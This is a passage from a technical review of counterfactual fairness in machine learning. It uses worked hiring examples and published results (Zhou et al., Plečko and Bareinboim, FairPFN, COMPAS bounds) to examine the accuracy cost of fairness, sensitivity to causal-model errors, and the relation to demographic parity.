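Most of these differences are tiny, as are many of those in the other direction. With 10 variables and the lower noise level, for instance, ℓ-IFair's RMSE was 0.623 ± 0.210 and ε-IFair's was 0.644 ± 0.262. The clearest difference on real data is on Adult, where ℓ-IFair was more accurate but slightly less fair, so the two methods could just be at different points on the same trade-off.

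### When a penalised model beats the Full model

In the table from Li and colleagues, both penalised models have a lower error than the Full model on all three datasets. Fairness cannot be the direct reason, because a constraint or penalty cannot reduce the lowest achievable error. The Full model can use every feature in any way, so if it belongs to the same class of models, it could make the same predictions as the penalised model. Whenever a penalised model does better on new data, something must have kept the Full model from reaching its lowest achievable error.

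Overfitting is one possible explanation. Li and colleagues split each dataset into 100 batches and learned a graph from each. A batch contained about 490 people for Adult and about 60 for COMPAS, and if they kept the split from their simulations, a fifth of those were for testing. With so few examples, a penalty that discourages large differences between predictions can also stop a model from fitting noise. In their simulations, with 1,000 people per dataset, the Full model had the lower error. Giving the Full model an ordinary safeguard against overfitting would test this explanation.

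The Full model may also have been badly trained. About a quarter of the people in Adult have a high income, so if the outcome is coded as 0 or 1, predicting 0.25 for everybody gives an RMSE of 0.433, the same as the Full model's. In Chikahara's tests, a Full model on the same dataset reached an AUC of 0.874, and a well-calibrated model with that AUC would have a much lower RMSE. The comparison is uncertain because Li and colleagues rebuilt part of their data from a fitted causal model and do not state the scale of the outcome. But if they used the usual 0 or 1 coding, their Full model had learned almost nothing useful, and outperforming it does not show that a model can be made fair without losing accuracy.

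## How much accuracy causal fairness must cost

The only feature in the hiring example is the test score, which A affects. An employer who avoids every descendant of A must therefore predict the same performance for everyone, which raises the mean squared error from 1 to 3. Predicting from inferred skill, U, treats counterfactual twins just as equally and has an error of 2, so half of the increase came from the employer's crude method. Some researchers have proved that no fair predictor can avoid the other half, while others argue that it only looks like a loss because the records used to measure accuracy are biased.

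### The smallest possible loss

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, derive the lowest error that any counterfactually fair predictor can reach. They assume that A is independent of the background terms, and that a person's features and value of A together determine those terms exactly. For simplicity, they also give A only two values. Under these assumptions, everyone has exactly one twin.

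Let φ be the most accurate predictor with no fairness constraint. For a person with features x and A = a, whose twin has features x′ and A = a′, the best fair prediction is

P(A = a) × φ(x, a) + P(A = a′) × φ(x′, a′)

In the hiring example, φ is the test score and the groups are the same size. The applicant with A = 1 and a score of 3 has a twin with a score of 1, so the formula gives ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2. Her skill U is 1, so this equals U + 1.

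Counterfactual fairness requires the same prediction for everyone with the same background terms, whatever their A. The single prediction with the smallest mean squared error for these people is their average outcome. If half of them have an expected outcome of 3 and half have 1, that prediction is 2. The prediction for one set of background terms does not affect the prediction for any other, so no fair predictor does better than one that predicts the average outcome for each set.

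It follows that the mean squared error must rise by at least

P(A = 0) × P(A = 1) × average of (difference between twins' expected outcomes)²

For the employer, this is ½ × ½ × 2² = 1, which equals the rise from 1 to 2. A larger model or data on more applicants cannot reduce it.

Better features would not narrow the gap either. If the employer could foresee the noise in job performance, the error would fall from 1 to 0 for the best unconstrained predictor and from 2 to 1 for the best fair predictor, so the difference would still be 1. Losses quoted as percentages therefore look small when outcomes are hard to predict, as with the 5 or 6 per cent rise in error in the law-school experiment.

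The minimum loss is zero when A has no effect on the outcome. This is why the insurer in the red-car example could treat twins alike and still predict accidents perfectly.

The minimum loss also depends on group sizes. If only 10 per cent of applicants had A = 1, it would be 0.1 × 0.9 × 4 = 0.36. The best fair prediction would be U + 0.2, which is 0.2 too high for the majority and 1.8 too low for the minority. The average loss is smaller than with equal groups, but 90 per cent of it comes from predictions about the minority.

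For yes-or-no outcomes, Zhou and colleagues measure loss by cross-entropy, which penalises a forecast more the lower the probability it gave to what happened. The minimum loss is then the amount of information that A carries about the outcome once the background terms are known. This loss can occur without any fall in the share of correct predictions. Suppose one of two twins has a 90 per cent chance of repaying a loan and the other has a 70 per cent chance. With groups of equal size, a fair model gives both 80 per cent. It still predicts repayment for both and is right 80 per cent of the time, but its average cross-entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.50.

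### Averaging over twins in practice

A lender could apply the averaging formula to an existing model without retraining it. Twins would get identical predictions even if the model were poor, provided the lender had the right twins. CAFP also averages two predictions, but it changes only the recorded value of A.

Mistakes about the twins have a limited effect if the model's predictions change smoothly. Zhou and colleagues show that if the estimated features of each twin are wrong by at most ε, and a one-unit change in the features changes a prediction by at most L, the average gap between true twins is at most Lε. Suppose the employer thinks that being in the group with A = 1 adds 2.5 points to the score, when it actually adds 2. The applicant with a score of 3 now gets a prediction of 1.75 and her true twin gets 2.25. The gap is 0.5 and the mean squared error is 2.56, both the largest possible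 under the theorem for a mistake of this size. If the employer instead thinks the group effect is 1.5 points, the gap is again 0.5, but the error is only 1.56 because the employer has corrected too little.

A model may also predict badly for estimated twins who look unlike anyone in its training data. Zhou and colleagues therefore add the twins to the training data and give each one the actual person's outcome.

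In simulations where every method had the true twins and background terms, averaging gave a lower error than training a model on U, although both were perfectly fair. With enough data the two should match, because the best prediction from U is the average outcome among people with that U, which is also what the averaging formula gives. The difference probably arose because outcomes vary more among people with the same U when A is not an input, which makes a model trained on U alone noisier.

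Zhou and colleagues also generated artificial records of law students from a model of the real records, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Averaging combined with the extra training on twins had a lower error than two earlier methods at the same level of fairness. If sex had as little effect in the artificial data as in Kusner and colleagues' model of the real data, there was little unfairness to remove.

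### The trade-off curve

An employer might accept some difference between twins in return for better predictions. The predictors in the earlier fairness penalty example have the form X − 2tA + t, which runs from X at t = 0 to U + 1 at t = 1. The gap between twins is 2(1 − t) and the mean squared error is 1 + t².

| t | Gap between twins | Mean squared error | Share of the full loss |
|---|---|---|---|
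| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.06 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 25% |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.56 | 56% |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 100% |

Halving the gap reduces accuracy a quarter as much as closing it completely does. Closing the last quarter of the gap reduces accuracy seven times as much as closing the first quarter.

No other predictor has a better trade-off. The most accurate predictions for two twins are 2 apart, so an employer who wants a gap of g has to move the predictions a total of 2 − g closer together. Squared error is smallest when each prediction moves half that distance, t. Because squared error grows faster than the distance moved, narrowing every pair's gap equally also adds less error than narrowing some gaps more than others.

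Now suppose that the employer adds λ times the gap to the mean squared error and minimises

1 + t² + 2λ(1 − t)

Increasing t raises the error at a rate of 2t and lowers the penalty at a rate of 2λ. The best choice is therefore t = λ, up to a maximum of 1, so any λ of 1 or more makes the predictions for twins identical. By contrast, the penalty on the squared gap led earlier to a correction of 4λ/(1 + 4λ), which approaches 1 as λ grows but never reaches it.

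The interventional penalties in Chikahara's simulations also avoided much of the loss by allowing a little unfairness.

### When luck also affects the features

Generali Lince and colleagues found a similar curve for their weaker form of counterfactual fairness. This form redraws the luck of each person's counterfactual twin, so it requires only that predictions for people of equal ability have the same distribution in each group.

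Finding the most accurate predictor that meets this condition is a problem in optimal transport, which studies how to turn one distribution into another most efficiently. At each level of ability, each group has its own distribution of the most accurate predictions. The task is to move all the groups to a common distribution while minimizing the average squared distance that predictions move. Because predictions are single numbers, the best way to do this keeps everyone's rank within their group. The solution is therefore the paper's method of averaging the groups' predictions at each rank, weighted by group size, which requires no search.

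Redrawing the luck can reduce the loss. Suppose the employer learns skill from a separate test, and luck, N, also affects the score. N is distributed symmetrically around zero with variance 1/2. The score is U + N for applicants with A = 0 and 2 + U − N for those with A = 1. Job performance is still the score plus noise.

If twins have the same luck, it raises one twin's score and lowers the other's. The best predictor that gives both the same prediction is U + 1, with a mean squared error of 2.5. If the luck is redrawn, X − 2A + 1 also counts as fair, because its predictions have the same distribution in both groups at every level of skill. Its error is only 2, but it gives different predictions to twins with the same luck. When luck is redrawn, opposite effects on individuals can cancel out among people of equal skill, as they can across the whole population under interventional fairness.

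Generali Lince and colleagues also give the best predictor when some unfairness is allowed. They measure unfairness by squared distances between the groups' predictions. To keep a share α of the original unfairness, the best predictor gives a weight of √α to the most accurate prediction and the remaining weight, t = 1 − √α, to the fair one. The loss in accuracy is then (1 − √α)² of the full loss. With α = 1/4, the two predictions have equal weight and the loss is a quarter of the full loss, as in the middle row of the table above. Their method can set the weights to meet a stated limit on unfairness, which is more useful to a regulated lender than choosing λ and measuring the unfairness afterwards.

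Limited data reduce accuracy further. Generali Lince and colleagues prove that the extra error from estimating the fair predictor shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of people in the data, so halving it takes about eight times as many people. No method can do better in the hardest cases their assumptions allow.

In one simulation, the fair predictor's RMSE was 101 times that of the unconstrained model, compared with 1.05 times on the law-school data. The simulated outcomes were almost perfectly predictable, so the unconstrained model could reach an RMSE of about 0.006. But ability raised outcomes in one group and lowered them in the other, so no fair predictor could do better than about 0.58. The fair predictor came close to that limit, so the ratio was large because the unconstrained model could predict so well. A method that enforced only demographic parity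 had an RMSE 85 times that of the unconstrained model, but it left a quarter of the unfairness between people of equal ability.

### Which causal paths the loss comes from

An employer with a good reason to keep some effects of A needs to know how much accuracy it would lose by removing each one. That loss can depend on the order of removal. In an earlier version of the hiring example, A = 1 brings one point from training open to everyone and one from a restricted course. Subtracting either point first raises the mean squared error by 0.25, from 1 to 1.25, and then subtracting the other raises it by 0.75, to 2.

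In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, Plečko and Bareinboim deal with this by averaging over every possible order, which gives each point a cost of 0.5. Economists call such an average a Shapley value. The paper applies it to three links between A and the outcome:

- the direct effect of A;
- the indirect effect through variables that A influences, such as education;
- the spurious link through variables that are related to A without being affected by it, such as age.

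In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, Plečko and Bareinboim trained neural networks to remove different combinations of these links while keeping the effects along the remaining links as large as in the recorded outcomes. The table shows how much removing each link reduced prediction quality.

| Data and sensitive attribute | Measure of loss | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census salaries, sex | Rise in RMSE (log salary) | about 0 | 0.06–0.07 | 0.02–0.03 |
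| COMPAS, race | Fall in AUC | about 0 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Credit card defaults, sex | Fall in AUC | about 0 | 0.05 | about 0 |

The total fall of 0.18 on COMPAS is large enough to take a model with an AUC of 0.70, for example, almost to chance. On the census data, removing the direct effect narrowed the gap between men's and women's predicted salaries by about 0.2 on the log scale, or roughly 20 per cent of salary, with almost no loss of accuracy. Removing the indirect effect narrowed the gap by less and caused most of the loss of accuracy.

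The paper concludes that there is almost always a trade-off between causal fairness and accuracy. It suggests that studies which found little or no trade-off often used a different standard, such as equalised odds, which requires equal error rates in each group. A perfect predictor meets that standard because it makes no errors. The paper's conclusion about the trade-off fits the results for indirect effects well, but removing the direct effect barely reduced accuracy in any of the three datasets.

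These figures do not estimate the accuracy lost under counterfactual fairness, because the paper uses a different standard. Its standard is stricter in two ways. It requires removing spurious links, which counterfactual fairness does not, and it requires the direct and indirect effects to be zero separately, so a predictor cannot use one to cancel the other. In the hiring example, this second requirement rules out X − 2A + 1, in which the direct effect −2A offsets the effect through the score. The only linear predictors left are constants, with an error of at least 3 instead of 2. But the paper limits only average effects across the population, which is less demanding than treating every pair of twins alike.

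The division could matter in court. Plečko and Bareinboim note that the European Court of Justice has, in some rulings, accepted a large enough loss of accuracy as a reason to allow a practice that disadvantages one group.

### Accuracy in an unbiased population

All these calculations treat the recorded outcomes as correct and the people in the data as representative. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, argue that what often matters is accuracy in an unbiased population. They prove that the most accurate counterfactually fair predictor in the biased data can also be the most accurate of all predictors in the unbiased population. For this to hold, A must have no effect on the outcome, and the association between them in the data must come from one of two kinds of selection:

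- **Selection on the label:** whether a person appears in the data depends on their outcome and on A. The overall rate of each outcome must also be the same in the data as in the unbiased population.
- **Selection on predictors:** whether a person appears in the data depends on their features and on A.

Here is an example of selection on the label. An employer has hired 100 people from each group, and half of each group perform well. The employer's records omit half of the good performers with A = 0, who left for other jobs, and half of the poor performers with A = 1, who left before their first review. In the records, 25 of the 75 people with A = 0 performed well, as did 50 of the 75 with A = 1. If the employer has no other features, the mean squared errors are:

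| Predicted chance of performing well | Error in the records | Error among everyone hired |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 if A = 0, 2/3 if A = 1 | 0.222 | 0.278 |
| 1/2 for everyone | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The fair predictor looks less accurate in the records but is more accurate among everyone the employer hired. The condition on overall rates also matters, because if the records omitted only the good performers with A = 0, 75 of the 175 people left would be good performers. The best fair prediction from the records would be 43 per cent, although the true rate is 50 per cent.

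Under selection on predictors, A adds no information about the outcome once the relevant features are known, even in the biased data. The best unconstrained predictor is therefore already fair, so requiring fairness doesn't reduce accuracy in either population.

Anthis and Veitch tested this on the Adult income data with an artificial sensitive attribute, A, that changed people's recorded race but not their income. They then introduced each kind of bias. Their fair predictor averages the predictions for A = 0 and A = 1 while keeping the features fixed, much as CAFP does. This is enough for counterfactual fairness here because A does not affect the outcome.

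| Bias in the training data | Accuracy in biased data, unconstrained → fair | Accuracy in unbiased data, unconstrained → fair | Accuracy in unbiased data after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection on the label | 87.7% → 86.1% | 85.7% → 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Selection on predictors | 86.6% → 86.6% | 87.0% → 87.0% | 86.8% |
| Errors in the recorded outcome | 82.8% → 77.0% | 80.3% → 82.0% | 86.7% |

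The first two rows match the theorem. In the third, the fair predictor did better than the unconstrained one on the unbiased data but was still almost 5 points less accurate than a model trained on correct outcomes. The theorem gives no guarantee when the recorded outcomes are wrong. Anthis and Veitch give the example of a reoffending dataset that records only the crimes the police detected and prosecuted.

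The hiring example shows why no general guarantee is possible. Suppose that Y = X + E is only a supervisor's rating, and that true performance may differ from it. The table gives each predictor's mean squared error against true performance.

| True performance | What the ratings got wrong | Error of X | Error of U + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X + E | Nothing | 1 | 2 |
| U + 1 + E | Group A = 1 rated 1 too high, group A = 0 rated 1 too low | 2 | 1 |
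| U + E | Group A = 1 rated 2 too high | 3 | 2 |

The scores and ratings are the same in all three rows, so the employer cannot tell from them which row is true. In the first row, A really affects performance, and fairness causes the full loss of accuracy. In the second, the fair predictor is the best possible. In the third, the fair predictor beats X, but predicting U would be better still, with an error of 1. The employer cannot learn from the ratings that everyone's prediction should be a point lower.

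Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, go further and measure accuracy in a hypothetical world where A has no effect on the outcome. After adjusting the data to approximate this world, they report that fairness and accuracy no longer conflict in simulations or in US mortgage data. The theorem of Zhou and colleagues leads to the same conclusion, because the minimum loss is zero when twins have the same expected outcome. The two papers therefore differ mainly on which outcomes should be used to judge a predictor.

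Leininger and colleagues defend the hypothetical world by assuming that differences between groups come entirely from past discrimination and biased data collection. If biased data collection made one group's repayment record look worse than it was, a lender's fair model may predict actual repayments better. But if past discrimination left that group with less money, its members may really default more often, and the lender bears the loss even though the cause was unjust.

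## Whether the causal model can be known well enough

Calculations of how much accuracy a predictor must lose to be fair assume that each person's counterfactual twin is known. If the causal model used to construct the twins is wrong, an unfair predictor can pass every check based on that model. It may also look unusually accurate, because it keeps some of the information that a fair predictor would discard.

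Ma, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data*, give an example. Race (A) affects education, education affects salary, and salary affects which car a person buys:

- Education: X₁ = A + U + E₁
- Salary: Y = X₁ + E₂
- Car: X₂ = Y + E₃

Let A be 0 or 1 with equal chance and let each noise term have variance 1. Suppose a modeller gets one arrow backwards and believes that cars affect salaries. Race then appears to have no effect on the car, so the modeller uses the car as a predictor without restriction. The table shows the best linear predictions of salary.

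| Predictor | True gap between twins | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 1 | 0.50 |
| Fair under the mistaken model | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Fair under the true model | 0 | 0.75 |

More than half of the gap remains, and the error rises by only 0.06, whereas true fairness would raise it by 0.25. A small loss of accuracy can therefore be a sign that the causal model is wrong.

An arrow missing from the causal graph can do more damage. If one race makes up only 10 per cent of the data, the fitted model may miss the effect of race on education. Both features then appear unaffected by race, and the unconstrained predictor counts as fair even though the full gap between races remains.

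### Three gaps in knowledge

A modeller may not know the graph, or may know it but not the equations. There may also be hidden common causes, which are unrecorded variables that influence two or more recorded ones. The definitions differ in which of these gaps they can tolerate.

| Aim | Graph | Equations | No hidden common causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional fairness | Enough to find an adjustment set | Not needed | Needed for A and the features |
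| Counterfactual fairness from non-descendants alone | Which features A affects | Not needed | Not needed |
| Counterfactual fairness from inferred background terms, or causal distance | Needed | Needed | Needed for A and the features |
| Path-specific fairness on average | All relevant paths | Not needed | Needed, also among the features |
| Path-specific fairness for each person | All relevant paths | Needed, unless an upper bound is enough | Needed, also among the features |

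### What no experiment can reveal

The equations are the hardest part of the causal model to learn, because two models can predict the same observational and interventional data and still imply different counterfactuals for every individual. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, shows that there is a whole range of such models. Each applicant has two potential scores, one with A = 0 and one with A = 1. Experiments can reveal how each score is distributed across applicants, but not the correlation ρ between the two, because no applicant's two scores are ever both observed.

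In the hiring example, the equation X = 2 + U for applicants with A = 1 corresponds to ρ = 1, and the rival equation X = 2 − U corresponds to ρ = −1. For values between these, an applicant's standing in one group only partly predicts what it would have been in the other. The employer's fair predictor, X − 2A + 1, treats twins alike only if ρ = 1. The table gives the typical (root mean square) gap between twins for other values of ρ.

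| ρ | Gap under X − 2A + 1 | Gap under X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 2.05 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.24 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 2.45 |
| −1 | 2 | 2.83 |

A sizeable gap returns even at a correlation of 0.9. The correction still reduces the gap at every value of ρ, so in this example a wrong equation weakens the protection but leaves applicants no worse off than they would be without the correction.

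Silva, a co-author of the original paper on counterfactual fairness, takes seriously the statistician Philip Dawid's complaint that such assumptions are metaphysical, since no experiment could refute some of them. Silva prefers to respond by reporting a range of possible values.

### How much unfairness hidden causes bring back

In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) deliberately misspecified the causal model. They trained a counterfactually fair predictor as if the features had no hidden common causes. They then generated a twin for each person from a second model, in which the features' background terms were correlated, and measured the squared gap between the predictions for the person and the twin.

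On the law-school data, with race as the sensitive attribute, unfairness rose as soon as the correlation moved away from zero, stayed fairly flat between 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. A second test used a 2014 survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service to predict health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organisation. A search for the most harmful correlations produced a similar curve. On both datasets, two ordinary predictors, one with race and one without, scored worse than the fair predictor at every level of correlation.

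That comparison uses two different measures. Kilbertus and colleagues scored the ordinary predictors by their squared distance from the fair predictor, not by the gap between twins. For the test score X in the hiring example, the first measure gives 1 and the second gives 4.

The results are also puzzling, because this kind of hidden cause should not make the predictor unfair. Suppose that grades are G = A + e₁ and test scores are L = G + e₂, where both background terms have variance 1 and their correlation is p. Regressing L on G and A gives a coefficient of 1 + p on G and −p on A. The residual is e₂ − p × e₁, which doesn't contain A, so a predictor based on it still treats twins alike. The same cancellation should occur with the polynomial equations in the experiments if the fits are exact. The unfairness therefore probably came mostly from the penalty on large coefficients used in fitting,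 and from numerical error. Kilbertus and colleagues suspected numerical instability at the highest correlations.

A hidden common cause of A and a feature is more dangerous, and the experiments did not include one. Suppose the groups' test scores differ by two points, and A causes only one of them. Region, which the employer doesn't record, causes the other. An employer who subtracts both points predicts 2 for an applicant with A = 1 and a score of 3. Her true twin has a score of 2 and gets a prediction of 3. The employer has overcorrected by one point and could not detect the error from its records.

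### Being fair under several models at once

If experts disagree about the causal model, an employer could try to make predictions that are fair under every candidate model. In *When Worlds Collide*, Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017) train a predictor with one penalty for each candidate model. Each penalty applies only when the predictions for a person and their twin differ by more than a tolerance ε. The worst-case penalty over possible causes of A in ℓ-IFair similarly guards against not knowing the graph.

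The tolerance is essential because exact fairness under many models leaves only constant predictions. In the hiring example, two models are enough to make a constant the best choice if skill is distributed symmetrically around zero. An applicant with A = 1 and a score of 3 has a twin with a score of 1 under one equation and −1 under the other, so all three people must get the same prediction. In general, predictions can depend only on how far someone's score is from their group's average, not on whether it is above or below. Average performance is the same at every distance, so the best the employer can do is predict 1 for everyone, with a mean squared error of 3.

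Allowing small gaps recovers some accuracy. If skill is normally distributed and the employer accepts gaps of up to 1 for 95 per cent of applicants, it can predict 1 + (X − 2A)/4. The error is then 2.56, compared with 2 if the employer knows that the first equation is true.

Russell and colleagues tried two candidate causal models for the law-school data and two for COMPAS. They chose the smallest penalty weight that kept at least 95 per cent of people within the limits under both models. On the law-school data, the error rose towards that of a constant prediction as they lowered ε. On COMPAS, their classifiers were clearly more accurate than a constant prediction even at strict settings of ε, and approached the accuracy of an unconstrained classifier at loose ones. However, they used only two models for each dataset, and adding more could tighten the constraint but not loosen it.

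A NIPS reviewer asked where the list of candidate models would come from. The method needs complete equations for each model, but algorithms that learn causal structure from data supply at most a graph. The guarantee also covers only the models on the list.

### Using only what the sensitive attribute cannot affect

An employer does not need equations if it uses only features that A does not affect. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (Zuo, Wei and colleagues, 2022) shows how to find these features when the direction of some arrows is unknown. Its algorithm sorts features into definite descendants of A, definite non-descendants, and possible descendants, which are descendants in some of the graphs that fit the data but not in others.

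If nothing in the data causes A, as is usual for sex, the last category is empty and every feature is either a definite descendant or a definite non-descendant. A partly directed graph is then as useful for this purpose as the full one. This result assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that the data are not a biased selection of people.

The table shows the average RMSE in simulations with 100 random graphs of each size. The Oracle model uses the non-descendants in the true graph.

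| Variables | Full model | Definite non-descendants and possible descendants | Definite non-descendants only | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.621 | 1.031 | 1.137 | 1.065 |
| 20 | 0.595 | 0.818 | 0.952 | 0.847 |
| 30 | 0.597 | 0.797 | 1.024 | 0.849 |
| 40 | 0.600 | 0.755 | 0.800 | 0.766 |

Using only definite non-descendants of A raised RMSE by between 33 and 83 per cent. Most of this increase came from discarding every feature that A affects rather than from uncertainty about the graph, since the Oracle model, which uses the true graph, showed between 59 and 86 per cent of the same increase. Adding the possible descendants lowered the error and left roughly a tenth of the Full model's unfairness.

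In the Portuguese student records also used to test ε-IFair, with sex as the sensitive attribute, the learned graph had sex affecting only four features: study time, going out, weekday drinking and weekend drinking. Dropping them raised RMSE only slightly, from 3.490 to 3.509, and lowered the measured gap between twins from 0.761 to zero. The accuracy lost with this approach therefore depends on how much A affects.

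The score of zero is weaker evidence of fairness than it looks. Zuo, Wei and colleagues generated the students' twins from the same learned graph they had used to select the features, so the selected features could not differ between twins. If sex also affects, say, school absences and the graph lacks that arrow, the score would still be zero.

### Bounding unfairness instead of estimating it

When the data fit many models, an auditor can report the range of unfairness across them. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, do this in three steps:

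1. Learn a graph with an algorithm that allows for hidden common causes, and use background knowledge to rule out impossible arrows.
2. Repeatedly draw equations and background terms that reproduce the data.
3. Calculate the effect of A under each draw, and report the interval that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

The method makes no assumption about the shape of the equations, but every recorded variable must be categorical. In a simulation with 50,000 records, the intervals contained the true direct, indirect and spurious effects.

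Rho and colleagues then examined the risk scores that the COMPAS software gave to defendants, counting a score above 5 out of 10 as high. They divided the gap between groups in the rate of high scores into a direct effect, an indirect effect through charges and prior offences, and a spurious link through other causes. The table gives 95 per cent intervals for each part's contribution, in percentage points.

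| Comparison | Observed gap | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American defendants against others | 25.4 | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 |
| Over 30 against under 30 | −20.2 | −45.1 to −3.3 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 |
| Men against women | 6.3 | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 |

The interval for the spurious link with age is 58 points wide, nearly three times the gap it is meant to explain. The bounds for counterfactual fairness are also wide, but some of them exclude zero. For a woman with at most two prior offences who faces a misdemeanour charge, being male would have raised the chance of a high score by between 8 and 47 points. For a woman with a longer record and a felony charge, it would have lowered the chance by between 2 and 41 points. If the graph is correct, these bounds are evidence that the scores are unfair to individuals, but the size of the effect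 is very uncertain.

The narrow interval for race is less reassuring, because the graph contains no causal path from race to the score. The direct and indirect effects are therefore zero by assumption, and the spurious link has to account for the whole gap. This makes COMPAS scores count as counterfactually fair with respect to race, regardless of the rest of the data. In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, which Bareinboim also co-wrote, race does affect reoffending indirectly in the same dataset. The bounds account for uncertainty about the equations, but on COMPAS they are computed from a single graph.

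The 95 per cent figure also depends on how often the procedure draws each kind of model, which the data do not determine. An auditor who wants a guarantee should report the smallest and largest values that fit the data, and that range would be wider still.

### Training on invented causal models

Some methods don't require the user to supply a causal model. Ma and colleagues propose one that learns a summary of the features from automatically generated twins. They assume that nothing causes A, and that the direct causes of the outcome predict it equally well in every group. The second assumption fails whenever A affects the outcome directly, for example if supervisors inflate one group's ratings.

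*FairPFN* (Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues, 2025) replaces the user's causal model with about 1.5 million invented ones. Each is a random network in which a yes-or-no attribute A has no causes. The network produces a biased dataset and a fair version of the outcomes, with every arrow out of A removed. A transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, learns to predict the fair outcomes from the biased data. Training took about three days on one graphics card. Afterwards, a user only has to supply a dataset and say which column is A.

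On 40 per cent of 600 simulated datasets, no other method beat FairPFN on both fairness and accuracy, even though two of those methods used the true causal quantities. The average effect of A on FairPFN's predictions was usually small but sometimes reached 0.2 in either direction, mostly on datasets with fewer than 250 records. On the law-school and Adult data, the measured effect was below 0.01, and accuracy was close to that of an unconstrained model.

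The results for individuals on Adult are less clear. The main text reports that predictions for twins differed by less than 0.2, but a caption in the appendix gives a maximum difference of 0.75. On the law-school data, removing the effect of race also made the predictions more strongly related to sex.

These are good results for a method that needs no graph, but FairPFN still relies on the causal assumptions built into the invented models. It makes the same predictions whenever the data are the same. The equations X = 2 + U and X = 2 − U can produce identical data, so FairPFN cannot make useful predictions that treat twins alike under both. The twins it protects depend on the kinds of equation that were common in training.

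Robertson and colleagues found that FairPFN fails and behaves like an ordinary classifier when the sensitive attribute A has causes or when there are several sensitive attributes. A user who chose FairPFN because the causal graph was unknown may have no way to tell that this has happened.

### Testing the model as well as the method

Robertson and colleagues scored FairPFN's fairness on real data using causal models that they fitted to assumed graphs. Their law-school graph has arrows from undergraduate grades to the entrance exam and from the exam to first-year grades, which Kusner and colleagues' graph lacked. The two papers therefore use different counterfactual twins to score fairness on the same survey. Kusner and colleagues also judged their predictors with a model they fitted themselves, as did Ehyaei and colleagues. Such tests show whether a method removes the unfairness that a particular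 model implies, but the results would be just as reassuring if the model were false.

Training under one model and scoring under another, as in the experiment with hidden causes, is more informative, but it still cannot show which model is true. The evidence that could show this depends on the application. If the concern is how an employer reacts to an applicant's apparent race, an experiment that randomises the names on applications measures that reaction directly.

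The order of events rules out many arrows in a causal graph, and data can test some of the independences that the missing arrows imply. Recording a suspected common cause, such as region, is better than assuming it has no influence. If the cause can't be recorded, the modeller can calculate how strong it would have to be to push unfairness past an agreed limit, and ask people who know the field whether a cause that strong is plausible.

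Evidence about the equations has to connect the two scores that nobody can observe together. Suppose the employer in the hiring example has a second measure of skill that A does not affect. Under X = 2 + U, test scores rise with this measure in both groups, but under X = 2 − U they fall among applicants with A = 1. If the measure has a correlation of 0.9 with test scores in each group, ρ must be at least 0.62, which limits the typical gap between twins under X − 2A + 1 to 0.87. With a correlation of 0.95, the typical gap is at most 0.62. The employer must still justify assuming that A does not affect the second measure.

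Some attributes, such as disability, can change during a person's life. Records of the same people before and after they become disabled would give each person's score with and without the disability, provided that little else changed in between. Such records don't exist for race, and usually don't exist for sex.

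## Whether a sensitive attribute's effect is the right thing to remove

Even if an employer knew every applicant's counterfactual twin, they would still have to decide whether treating twins alike is a good aim. Some critics think it is just a more complicated form of demographic parity. Others think it leads to worse decisions for everyone involved, or doubt that "the same person with a different race" means anything.

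### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group:

P(Ŷ = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ = y | A = a′)

Checking demographic parity requires only the predictions and each person's group. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness adds almost nothing to it.

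They first prove that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity if the background terms are independent of A. The predictor U + 1 satisfies both standards. Without that independence, the result may not hold. In the earlier university example, suppose that poverty causes disability and disability affects nothing. Predictions from poverty alone are counterfactually fair, but they average 65.7 per cent for students with a disability and 72.3 per cent for the others. Silva makes the same point in his reply, and adds that path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness have no simple link to demographic parity either.

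Sex and race usually have no causes in the data, so counterfactual fairness with respect to them often implies demographic parity. When it does, auditors have a simple test, because predictions that differ between groups are not counterfactually fair. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) derives this implication for a model of the Berkeley admissions without hidden common causes. It also warns that demographic parity is subject to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the combined data disappears or reverses within subgroups. Counterfactual fairness has the same problem in this model because it also counts the effect of sex through choice of department.

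The second half of the argument is much weaker. Rosenblatt and Witter claim that a "trivial" modification makes any predictor with demographic parity counterfactually fair. They relabel the prediction as the person's background term and define a new predictor that copies this term. The new predictor doesn't include A in its formula, so changing A leaves the prediction unchanged.

Suppose an employer hires everyone with above-average skill from the group with A = 0 and picks half of the other group by lottery. This satisfies demographic parity, since the employer hires 50 per cent of each group. But an applicant with A = 1 and a skill of 2 has an even chance of a job, while her twin with A = 0 is certain to get one. Under the modification, "hired" or "rejected" would become her background term, and the decision would count as fair. But the employer used her group to reach that decision, so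 the label can't be a background term unaffected by A.

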